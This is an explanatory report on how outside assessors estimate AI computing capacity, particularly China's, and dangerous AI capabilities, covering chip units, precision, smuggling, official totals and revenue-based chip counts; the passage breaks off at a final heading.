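# Estimating hidden AI compute and dangerous AI capabilities from the outside

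## What outside assessors count and what they can see

Companies and governments seldom publish a full account of their AI computing power, the models they have trained with it, or the harm those models could do. Outside assessors estimate these things without full access to the developer's or state's records, sites or models. They include research institutes, market analysts, journalists, prosecutors and government laboratories. Officials now use their estimates in export policy, economic analysis and cyber defence, although competent assessors often publish very different figures for what looks like the same thing.

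Estimates of China's AI compute (the capacity of specialised chips to do the calculations behind AI) differ in their units, their dates and the chips they cover. China's industry ministry put the total at 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026); one exaflops is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria added up every source of chips, including machines that Chinese firms rent in other countries. He reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, meaning the peak calculating speed of 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, used customs records to estimate that about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China.

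### Chips, models and capabilities

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple sums at once. Its rated speed is the most operations it can perform in a second, and it depends on the precision, which is the number of bits each number takes up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second at eight bits. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's speed, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. If a national total in exaflops has no stated precision, like the one Xinhua reported, the number of chips it represents could therefore vary by a factor of two.

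AI chips are the easiest thing for assessors to count, because they are physical and few firms can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the leading-edge ones, and three firms supply most of the fast memory they use. The five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million by late 2025. An H100 cost $34,000 at its release, and an AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Anyone who acquires 100,000 of them has to spend billions of dollars, take delivery somewhere and find a power supply.

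Developers use chips mainly for training and inference. In training, they run data through a model for weeks or months, adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours, a figure ChinaTalk used in a companion estimate. Running continuously, 10,000 such chips would finish that training in about twelve days and could then serve customers or train another model. A chip count therefore puts an upper limit on how much training a developer could have done, but doesn't show how many models it trained.

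A model's weights, the internal numbers adjusted during training, are stored as a computer file. Anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost, without a factory order or a customs entry. Running the model at scale still takes chips, but an assessor who learns of one copy knows very little about how many others exist or who has them.

Dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into defended networks or helping to make a biological weapon, are even harder to assess. At present nobody can list them by inspecting a model's weights, so assessors have to give the model a task and observe what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts,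 according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI presents such results as a minimum, since the same model might do more with better tools, a bigger budget or human help. However, the test was easier than AISI intended because a router error gave the models a head start and no human defenders were on duty, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported.

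### Secrecy and the traces it leaves

Much of what assessors cannot see is ordinary business information. Developers do not want rivals to know their capacity, and cloud companies, which rent out computing, do not discuss their customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity directly over several years. It reported that capacity as electrical power, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. For Google DeepMind, which shares its parent company's chips with cloud customers and other Google products, the estimate ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million. This commercial secrecy is incomplete, because firms that keep their capacity private still report earnings, apply for building permits and talk to investors.

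Chinese firms' rental of chips abroad mostly falls into the same category. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that these arrangements are neither secret nor illegal under US law. Some deals become public, such as Tencent's $1.2 billion contract for access to 15,000 chips through a Japanese provider, but the total is not public. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would answer. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, Cassia King could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

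Smuggling can be easier to pin down than this lawful trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The comparison is loose, since King was looking for outer bounds and Epoch AI for a likely range, but law-breaking leaves evidence that private contracts do not. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and people who evade the rules falsify paperwork, which prosecutors later present in court. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers had gone to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that would need authorisation over the phone network, cites the case to show that such evidence comes late,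 because investigators reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards.

Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise to find customers. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. From the stock that sellers mentioned, they estimated that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024, but warned that the data was patchy and probably unreliable. Smuggling may also show up in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as how each country records goods in transit.

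A state trying to hide compute can remove most of these traces by classifying the buyer, keeping the case out of court and leaving the site out of its statistics. China's government knows more than it publishes. A national platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, but outsiders mostly get a single total. Nick Corvino, who made ChinaTalk's companion estimate from the demand side, allowed 45,000 H100-equivalents for surveillance, military-related and industrial AI. He had less confidence in that number than in any other, because military use leaves essentially no public trace.

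Data centres are harder to hide than spending. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of one data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, using satellite images, company disclosures, a model of the cooling equipment and other inputs. Huawei does not conceal that site, but satellite images would work in much the same way for a site whose owner disclosed nothing, provided that somebody knew where to look and the site looked like a data centre from above.

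Corvino raised DeepSeek's disclosed training figure by half, reasoning that Chinese developers like to appear efficient and, with export controls under debate, have reason to understate how many chips they need. The adjustment rests on a judgement about incentives that can't be tested from the disclosed figure alone.

### Who does the estimating

Epoch AI builds its counts from company earnings, press reports and analysts' public releases. It publishes its data and methods, so outsiders can also see its mistakes. In April 2026 it corrected an error that had inflated its estimate of the world's total AI compute by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5 percent. Its ownership figures record which company owns the chips, which is often not the company using them. CNAS does similar work with a focus on policy. Its researchers' estimate of chip smuggling in 2024 became the starting point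 for ChinaTalk's estimate and part of Epoch AI's, so agreement among the three is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Commercial analysts have more data than they publish. According to its *Datacenter Industry Model*, SemiAnalysis tracks more than 6,000 data centres through permits, property records, public-records requests and satellite images. It sells the results to cloud companies, chip suppliers and investors, and people who have not paid cannot check the model. Epoch AI relies heavily on the publicly available part of such research, so errors in it could also affect free estimates. Satellite images do not show the chips themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats the images as a check on construction and a rough guide to capacity, useful partly because construction does not always match the timelines companies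 announce.

Investigators study single cases in depth. Prosecutors can compel testimony and seize records, journalists cultivate sources, and C4ADS, a non-profit group in Washington, traces illicit networks through trade and corporate records. Their findings can be very specific. For example, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own count across the company's sites came to about 86,000. The unexplained gap of about 50,000 does not prove that the processors went to China, and it does not show how many other companies have similar gaps.

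An assessor needs the developer's cooperation to test a model's capabilities, unless the weights are public. AISI, which dates from 2023, has studied more than 30 leading systems. For its hacking tests, developers switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, had more access than most in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they used them. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers supply the access and the computing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that any company could have withdrawn without the public hearing of it, and that METR's need to stay on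 good terms with the companies influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions.

Treaty inspectors do not exist yet, but unlike everyone above, they would have a declaration to check and the right to check it. Their main worry would be undeclared compute, meaning chips or sites that a party had not reported. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start tracking chips now and require large providers to report where their data centres are, so that a later agreement has records to start from. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on the fact that few companies make AI chips, which its drafters think makes production feasible to monitor. They concede that China's growing domestic industry complicates this.

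### Ranges and simulations

Most serious estimates come with a 90% interval, a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Estimators usually calculate it with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, works out the total, and repeats this many thousands of times.

A toy case shows the mechanics. Suppose investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, and nobody knows what share of all smuggled chips that is. An assessor considers any share, or detection rate, from 10 to 80 percent equally likely. The simulation takes three lines:

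1. Draw a detection rate at random between 10 and 80 percent.
2. Divide 100,000 by it and write down the answer.
3. Repeat 200,000 times and sort the answers.

A draw of 50 percent gives 200,000 chips, and a draw of 20 percent gives 500,000. The median, or middle answer, is about 222,000. The 90% interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of answers, runs from about 131,000 to 741,000.

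The assessor's guess about the detection rate was symmetric, but the interval stretches much further above the median than below it because the calculation divides by a small number. If the assessor allows the rate to be as low as 5 percent, the median barely moves, to 235,000, but the top of the interval jumps to 1.14 million. The upper end of a published range can likewise depend on one pessimistic assumption, and it is worth finding out which.

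Real simulations draw many inputs at once, but their estimates are limited by what the person who chose the inputs knew. Zakaria's median for chips smuggled into China in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news broke of an alleged scheme involving executives of the server maker Supermicro. More draws would not have produced that increase, because they only reduce the random error in the calculation.

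### Who relies on the estimates

Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries' computing capacity and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so much there is opaque. A US export rule depends partly on whether selling chips to China would take supply away from American customers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the rule contains no method for deciding this, then proposed one. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

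Overestimates and underestimates can both do harm. If assessors put China's compute too low, American officials may believe that leaking controls are working and be unprepared for a strong Chinese model. If assessors put it too high, officials may scrap controls that do work, or race against a rival who is further behind than they think. Under a treaty, an overestimate could lead to a false accusation, while an underestimate could let a hidden data centre go unnoticed. Underestimating dangerous capabilities looks worse than overestimating them, since a developer might release a model that helps attackers before anyone has strengthened the defences. But overestimating them can keep a useful model from people who would have done no harm with it.

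Some decisions would be the same even if the estimate behind them were far off. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping export controls because Huawei cannot match Nvidia. It deliberately credits Huawei with 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and still finds that this comes to only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power. An assessor could be wrong by a factor of two without changing that conclusion. A treaty inspector looking for one undeclared site of 80,000 chips in a country with millions could not tolerate an error that large.

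## Choosing the unit and the boundary of a compute count

Before counting, an assessor has to choose a unit and decide which chips to include. Several of the widest disagreements over China's compute shrink or disappear when the figures use the same unit and boundary.

### Dies, chips and servers

The Chinese supercomputer LineShine has topped the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers since June 2026. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) lists 22,680 servers with two processors each. Each processor holds two dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. The correct count for LineShine is therefore 22,680, 45,360 or 90,720, depending on whether the unit is the server, the processor or the die.

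The most convenient unit depends on the evidence. Factory output is counted in dies, sales figures mostly in chips, and customs records often in servers. To convert between them, an assessor has to know how many dies go into each chip and how many chips go into each server.

A compute count also depends on which chips qualify as AI chips. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by a Chinese state research institute for telecoms and computing, cites the market research firm IDC as saying that more than 2.7 million accelerator cards were sold in China in 2024. The chips that ChinaTalk lists as legally imported or made in China add up to about 4.4 million over more than five years. IDC probably includes many smaller cards that ChinaTalk leaves out. Even ChinaTalk's 4.4 million chips have the combined peak speed of only about 1.4 million H100s, because most are much weaker than an H100.

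### Precision, peak speed and achieved speed

Counting operations per second accounts for the differences between chips, but the result depends on which numerical precision the assessor chooses. LineShine's peak is 2.7 exaflops at 64 bits, the precision that scientific simulations traditionally use. It is 5.4 exaflops at 32 bits, 11 at 16 bits and about 40 at 8 bits. AI developers mostly work at 16 bits or fewer.

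Peak speed is what a chip could do if its arithmetic units never had to wait for data from memory and other chips, but in practice they do. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops, about 80 percent of its 64-bit peak, in the test that decides the TOP500 ranking, which solves a huge system of linear equations. It reached only 0.022 exaflops in a companion test that is closer to what scientific programs do, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The highest and lowest of these figures for LineShine differ by a factor of about 1,800.

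Training an AI model falls in between. CAICT considers a cluster fairly good if it achieves 40 to 50 percent of its theoretical peak in training. Estimating how long a particular training run would take requires the achieved speed. For a national stock of compute, assessors generally use the peak, because manufacturers publish it, while achieved speed changes with the software, the network and the model.

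A chip's peak figure can overstate its performance in use. ChinaTalk warns that it is uncertain whether Chinese AI chips perform as specified. The official 16-bit speed of Huawei's Ascend 910B is 80 trillion operations per second higher than its predecessor's, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributed only 75 percent of this theoretical gain to better hardware.

Nvidia also publishes a "sparse" speed, which is double the ordinary "dense" one. This speed applies only when half of certain numbers in the calculation are zeros in a regular pattern, so the chip can skip them. Most AI work does not meet that condition, but some owners use the doubled figure. IHEP's *计算系统*, a page about the computing cluster at Beijing's Institute of High Energy Physics, lists each Nvidia A800 at 625 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while the chip's dense speed is 312 trillion.

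### The H100-equivalent and its limits

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both use dense peak speed at 8 bits and express it in H100s:

**H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak dense 8-bit speed)**

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead.

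The formula works badly for the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its limits on chip speed in October 2023. Nvidia rates it at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.15 of an H100. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 H20s, which the formula counts as 223,658 H100e. Yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference.

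The reason is that a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each word or part of a word, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 can read 4.0 terabytes per second, and the H100 can read 3.35. Measured by memory speed, China's H20s would equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times the standard count of 224,000. Real use falls between the two counts, since processing a long prompt requires a lot of arithmetic. But an estimate of how many users Chinese companies could serve would be far too low if it started from the standard count.

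The formula errs in the other direction for the H800, an earlier chip for the Chinese market. ChinaTalk counts each H800 as a full H100 because the two do arithmetic at roughly the same speed, but Nvidia had slowed the connections between H800s to satisfy the export rules of the time. The slower connections matter most in large training runs, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results.

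The choice of 8 bits also affects how chips rank. LineShine comes to about 20,000 H100e at 8 bits but only about 11,000 at 16 bits, because its 8-bit speed is nearly four times its 16-bit speed, while the H100's is only twice. Converting a 16-bit total into H100e, as is necessary with China's official figures, is therefore an approximation. It works well for Nvidia's A100, H100 and H20, which all run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

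### Deciding which chips belong in the total

A chip can be sold long before it is used. Epoch AI mostly counts chips when their designer records the revenue, which happens on delivery to the immediate customer. That customer may be a company that assembles servers for someone else, and installing the finished servers can take weeks or months more.

Such delays matter when capacity is growing quickly. The industry ministry's total for China rose from 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026 to 2,592 three months later, according to Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026). Two assessors using the same method on dates a quarter apart could differ by 19 percent. A total can also include unfinished sites. CAICT lists Shenzhen's 62 exaflops alongside other cities' figures, but that number includes capacity still under construction.

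Installed chips may be idle, and official utilisation rates do not necessarily show how many. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026) gives a national rate of 71.4 percent, but that rate is for racks, the cabinets that hold servers, across computing facilities of every kind. Multiplying installed AI compute by 0.714 would therefore not give the amount in use.

Companies often don't own the AI chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest users but hardly appear in Epoch AI's ownership data, because they rent nearly all of their chips. The data's main category for China covers chips sold through official channels to companies based there. Smuggled chips have a separate category, which is off by default. Neither category includes chips that Chinese firms rent from foreign clouds.

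An American cloud company may own an H100 in Malaysia that runs a Chinese developer's model. The chip counts toward Malaysia's total by location, the American total by ownership and China's total by use. Each boundary is reasonable, but adding a count by owner to a count by user would include the chip twice. Use is probably the most relevant boundary for export controls on training. A treaty inspector who can visit only sites inside a country would need to count by location.

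Some counts, including ChinaTalk's, are cumulative and do not subtract chips that have worn out. ChinaTalk acknowledges this omission, which probably has little effect so far. The oldest large group in its count, the A100s bought between 2020 and 2022, makes up less than 4 percent of the compute inside China, so the total would barely change even if all of them had failed. The omission will matter more as the large purchases of 2024 and 2025 age.

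### Converting China's official total

China's National Data Administration reported 1.59 million petaflops (1,590 exaflops) of AI compute at the end of 2025. The English-language report in Global Times leaves out the precision, but *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026) gives it as 16 bits.

At 16 bits the H100's dense speed is 989 trillion operations per second (989 teraflops), half its 8-bit speed. The conversion takes two steps:

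1. 1,590 exaflops × 1,000,000 = 1,590,000,000 teraflops.
2. 1,590,000,000 ÷ 989 = about 1.6 million H100e.

If all the facilities behind the total reported Nvidia's sparse speeds, the right divisor would be twice as large and the answer would be about 800,000. If only some did, the answer would be between 800,000 and 1.6 million. The Institute of High Energy Physics is one example of such reporting, but it doesn't show how common the practice is.

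ChinaTalk's April 2026 count totals 2.8 million H100e, of which about 1.8 million are inside China. Of those, roughly 460,000 were bought legally from abroad, 904,000 were made by Chinese companies and 452,000 were smuggled. The smuggling figure is far less certain than the other two and rests partly on simulation. Chinese firms rent the remaining H100e abroad, just over a million, which is also a simulated estimate. The official figure of 1.6 million describes facilities in China, so the fair comparison is with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million.

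The two totals are close, but they may not cover the same chips. Owners of smuggled chips may not report them to the authorities, and without those chips ChinaTalk's count falls to about 1.4 million, which is below the official figure. The official total may also include older or smaller cards that ChinaTalk leaves out. These errors could be cancelling out. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that either total is wrong by a factor of five, unless both have missed the same large group of chips.

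### How 90 exaflops became 788

The ministry's figure for China's AI compute at the end of 2024 was 90 exaflops, out of 280 exaflops of total compute, according to China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025). Its figure for the end of June 2025 was 788 exaflops, according to Gu's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (2025). Taken at face value, these figures imply that China's AI compute grew almost ninefold in six months.

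Nearly all of the increase came in one quarter. The ministry's figure for the first quarter of 2025 was 748 exaflops, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). If both figures were measured at 16 bits, going from 90 to 748 exaflops would have required installing about 665,000 H100e in three months. That is almost half of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China had bought legally or made itself by 2026.

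A change of unit explains the figures much better. CAICT labels the 788 as a 16-bit figure. In a report covered by Gu, IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's AI compute in 2024 at 725.3 exaflops, and the ministry's 748 for the following quarter is in line with that. The 90 cannot plausibly be a 16-bit figure, because it would equal only 91,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk estimates that China had bought more than that in H800s alone by the end of 2023.

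The ministry's 90 was probably a 32-bit figure, though China Daily's report of it does not state the precision. The ministry was adding AI chips to ordinary processors and needed a common scale for both. AI chips are much slower at 32 bits than at 16. An Nvidia A100 performs 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second but 312 trillion at 16 bits, a ratio of 16. For LineShine's processors the ratio is only two. IDC's figure for 2024 is eight times the ministry's, which is about what a national mix of AI chips and ordinary processors might produce.

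Older figures still circulated after the change. CAICT's November 2025 report gives 215.5 exaflops for China's eight national computing hubs in early 2025, just after the national figure of 788, and says AI compute made up 80.8 percent of the hubs' total, or about 174 exaflops. China Daily's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* gives 620 exaflops for the same hubs a few months later. The 174 is too small to fit well with the new national figures, yet it is almost twice the old national figure of 90. A change of precision alone does not explain this, so the agencies may also have defined AI compute differently.

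### Two official totals for mid-2026

Xinhua's *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026) reports the ministry's figure for the end of June 2026 as 2,185 exaflops at 16-bit precision, up 177 percent in a year. That growth implies about 788 exaflops for June 2025, so the ministry's series has kept the same unit since then.

Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the director of the National Institute of Data Development gave a figure of 2.4 million petaflops, or 2,400 exaflops, for the same date. The director described this as growth of 50.9 percent since the end of 2025, which is consistent with the data administration's figure of 1,590 exaflops for that time. Daily News' *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS* gives the administration's own July figure as 2,450 exaflops at 16 bits.

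| Date | Official body | Exaflops | Million H100e (dense 16-bit) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| June 2025 | Industry ministry | 788 | 0.80 |
| December 2025 | Data administration | 1,590 | 1.61 |
| March 2026 | Industry ministry | 1,882 | 1.90 |
| June 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,185 | 2.21 |
| June 2026 | National Institute of Data Development | 2,400 | 2.43 |
| July 2026 | Data administration | 2,450 | 2.48 |
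| September 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,592 | 2.62 |

Both bodies' totals cover AI compute in the whole country, but at the end of June they differed by 215 exaflops, or about 217,000 H100e. Neither the date nor the stated precision explains the gap, so the remaining explanation is the boundary of each count. One body may include facilities that the other leaves out, or count new sites at an earlier stage. The second explanation is plausible because the totals were almost equal in the summer of 2025, when the data administration reported 780 exaflops. The announcements do not list the facilities counted, so outsiders cannot tell from them which explanation is right.

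The data administration also publishes a narrower figure for its national monitoring platform, which can assign work to some facilities. In July 2026 the platform covered 1,450 of the 2,450 exaflops. At the end of 2025, according to Global Times, it had 110 exaflops available for scheduling, or 7 percent of the national total at the time. The 1,450 may include capacity that the platform can only monitor, so the two figures can't be used to measure growth in schedulable compute.

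### The "dark compute" comparison

In April 2026, The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* reported a much larger discrepancy, between the ministry's latest total and the Top500, the ranking that LineShine now leads. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reported the ministry's total as 1,882 exaflops at the end of March. A ratio of 6,000 implies that the Chinese machines on the list had a combined score of about 0.3 exaflops.

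The ministry's total is the whole country's 16-bit capacity. A Top500 score is the speed one supercomputer achieved in a 64-bit test, and the list includes only machines whose owners submit results. The Star notes that the two are not directly comparable. It estimates that 1,882 exaflops would be between 120 and 230 by the Top500's standard, which reduces the ratio to between 400 and 700.

Even that conversion is rough. The Top500 organisation also publishes results for a mixed-precision test, which uses faster, less precise arithmetic for part of the work. LineShine scored 3.6 times as high on this test as on the 64-bit test, while a SoftBank machine with newer Nvidia chips scored 24.4 times as high. The Star's range is based on a factor of about 8 to 16. If the factor for most of China's AI chips is closer to that of the SoftBank machine, the Star's adjusted total is too high.

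Most of the remaining gap exists because the Top500 leaves out many machines, and it does so outside China too. Epoch AI estimates the world's AI compute at 20 million H100e, which equals about 19,800 exaflops at 16 bits. The 500 machines on the November 2025 list totalled 15 exaflops. By the method behind the headline, the world had about 1,300 times as much compute as the Top500 showed. Most commercial AI data centres do not take part in the ranking. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes the record low number of new entries in November to hardware going to these centres.

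China has withheld some machines as well. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500, said in 2023 that the country had stopped submitting its most advanced systems. LineShine's entry in June 2026, at 2.198 exaflops, is enough by itself to bring the ratio below 1,200, even against the ministry's larger total for September. The list still includes only 18 Chinese systems, compared with 163 American ones, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). The Top500 is therefore a poor guide to how much AI compute either country has.

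### One fleet, five totals

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of unit and boundary affects a compute count, even when nobody is hiding anything and every input is certain. Suppose a country's companies have bought 400,000 H100s and 1 million H20s. Of these, 50,000 H100s are still in warehouses and 100,000 H20s have failed. The rest are running inside the country. The companies also rent 200,000 H100s abroad. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, and training achieves 40 percent of peak speed.

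| Question | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---:|
| How many chips have the companies bought? | 400,000 + 1,000,000 | 1.4 million chips |
| How much peak speed have they bought? | 400,000 + 150,000 | 550,000 H100e |
| How much is installed and working in the country? | 350,000 + 135,000 | 485,000 H100e |
| How much can the companies use, at home and abroad? | 485,000 + 200,000 | 685,000 H100e |
| What training speed can the working chips in the country achieve? | 485,000 × 989 teraflops × 40% | 192 exaflops at 16 bits |

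## Counting chips from sales and production

Most counts of AI chips start with the companies that sell them. Nvidia, the largest, reports its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold, so assessors divide the revenue by an estimated price. Huawei publishes too little about its AI chips for that to work. Assessors instead examine the steps in making its chips and look for the part in shortest supply.

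### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data explains the calculation for Nvidia. The company's accounts separate data-centre sales from gaming and car chips, and split data-centre sales into computing and networking equipment. Between 95 and 99 percent of the computing revenue probably comes from hardware, and the rest from software and cloud services. Epoch splits the hardware revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls, then divides each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips.

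The H20 is a convenient example because nearly all H20s went to China. In the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion, about 13 percent of it from the H20. Press reports mostly put the chip's price between $12,000 and $15,000. Epoch AI uses a range of $10,000 to $15,000, with a central value of about $12,200.

1. $102.3 billion × 97% = $99.2 billion of hardware.
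2. $99.2 billion × 13% = $12.9 billion of H20s.
3. $12.9 billion ÷ $12,200 = about 1.06 million chips.
4. 1.06 million × 0.15 = about 159,000 H100e.

Every input except the total revenue is uncertain. If the H20's share could have been anywhere from 11 to 15 percent, the lowest share and highest price give about 713,000 chips, while the highest share and lowest price give 1.52 million. But the errors are unlikely to all push the estimate in the same direction. A Monte Carlo simulation that draws each input separately gives a 90% interval of about 810,000 to 1.35 million chips, or 120,000 to 200,000 H100e. The price accounts for more than half of the uncertainty.

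Epoch AI's January 2026 table gives 963,000 H20s for calendar 2024, which leaves out the last month of Nvidia's fiscal year. Its intervals are about as wide as the one calculated here. For example, its estimate for the last quarter of 2024 is 325,000 chips, with a range of 251,000 to 424,000. Reuters reported that analysts also estimated about 1 million H20s for the year. The analysts' estimate is weak confirmation because the price range in the calculation comes partly from the same Reuters report.

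Nvidia's main chips are harder to count because the company sells some of them inside complete servers, so part of the revenue pays for other components. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server cost about 38 percent more than the chips alone. Most buyers get their servers from other manufacturers, so the effect on Nvidia's average price is much smaller, but its exact size is unknown. Epoch AI allows for this by widening the price ranges.

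In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave shipment figures that outsiders could check their estimates against. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, and 6 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Huang was counting the two dies in each Blackwell chip separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips. The revenue model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

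The close match on Hopper is less impressive than it looks. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that fixing a coding error pushed the Hopper estimate above Huang's figure, and that the researchers then raised their price assumptions, which nearly cancelled the increase. The Blackwell estimate is 15 percent too low, perhaps because the researchers assumed prices that were too high or credited too much revenue to Hopper.

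### Chips that cloud companies design themselves

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025 and said that custom chips made up roughly 65 percent of this, or $13 billion. Google probably accounted for about $12 billion of that.

No published price exists, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then allows for Broadcom's profit margin:

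**price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)**

Analysts disagree about the seller's margin by roughly 15 percentage points. A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000 at a 50 percent margin and about $14,300 at 65 percent. If Google had spent its $12 billion entirely on such chips, it would have bought 1.2 million at the lower margin and 840,000 at the higher one.

The split between chip models can matter even more. A January 2026 revision used an earlier assumed date for Google's switch to newer TPUs. According to the changelog, this and a change to the margins raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5 percent, but their computing power by 36 percent.

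The error was larger for Amazon's chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI said it was "relatively confident" that Amazon had received more than 2 million Trainium2 chips, and its central estimate was about 2.5 million. It based this mainly on the size of two large data centres. In February Amazon said it had 1.4 million. Epoch adopted Amazon's figure and later published a version of its data-centre calculation, which gives 1.9 million with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million, a range that only just includes Amazon's figure.

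### Dividing the chips among owners

A sales total doesn't show who owns the chips. Nvidia says how much of its data-centre revenue comes from large cloud companies, usually about half, but doesn't name them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data divides this half among them using outside estimates. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, or about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000.

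The researchers checked their estimates against the buyers' own accounts. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was investing heavily in AI. The researchers therefore raised their estimate of Meta's share to about 13 percent. They also assumed that the large buyers got 3 to 6 percent more chips than their spending would suggest, because these companies pay lower prices.

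The Information reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Nvidia's Blackwell equipment. Amazon and Google were making more of their own chips by then, but orders of this size make it unlikely that they had largely stopped buying Nvidia's. Some orders were later cancelled or delayed, so press reports like this one aren't enough to work out an exact share.

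CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, publishes enough data for a separate estimate. It reported its chip count at the end of 2024 (250,000) and the electrical capacity of its data centres through 2025. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate how many chips CoreWeave had at the end of 2025, and calculated that renting them out would have brought in about $4.9 billion that year, compared with the $5.1 billion in revenue that CoreWeave reported.

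### The 2026 results

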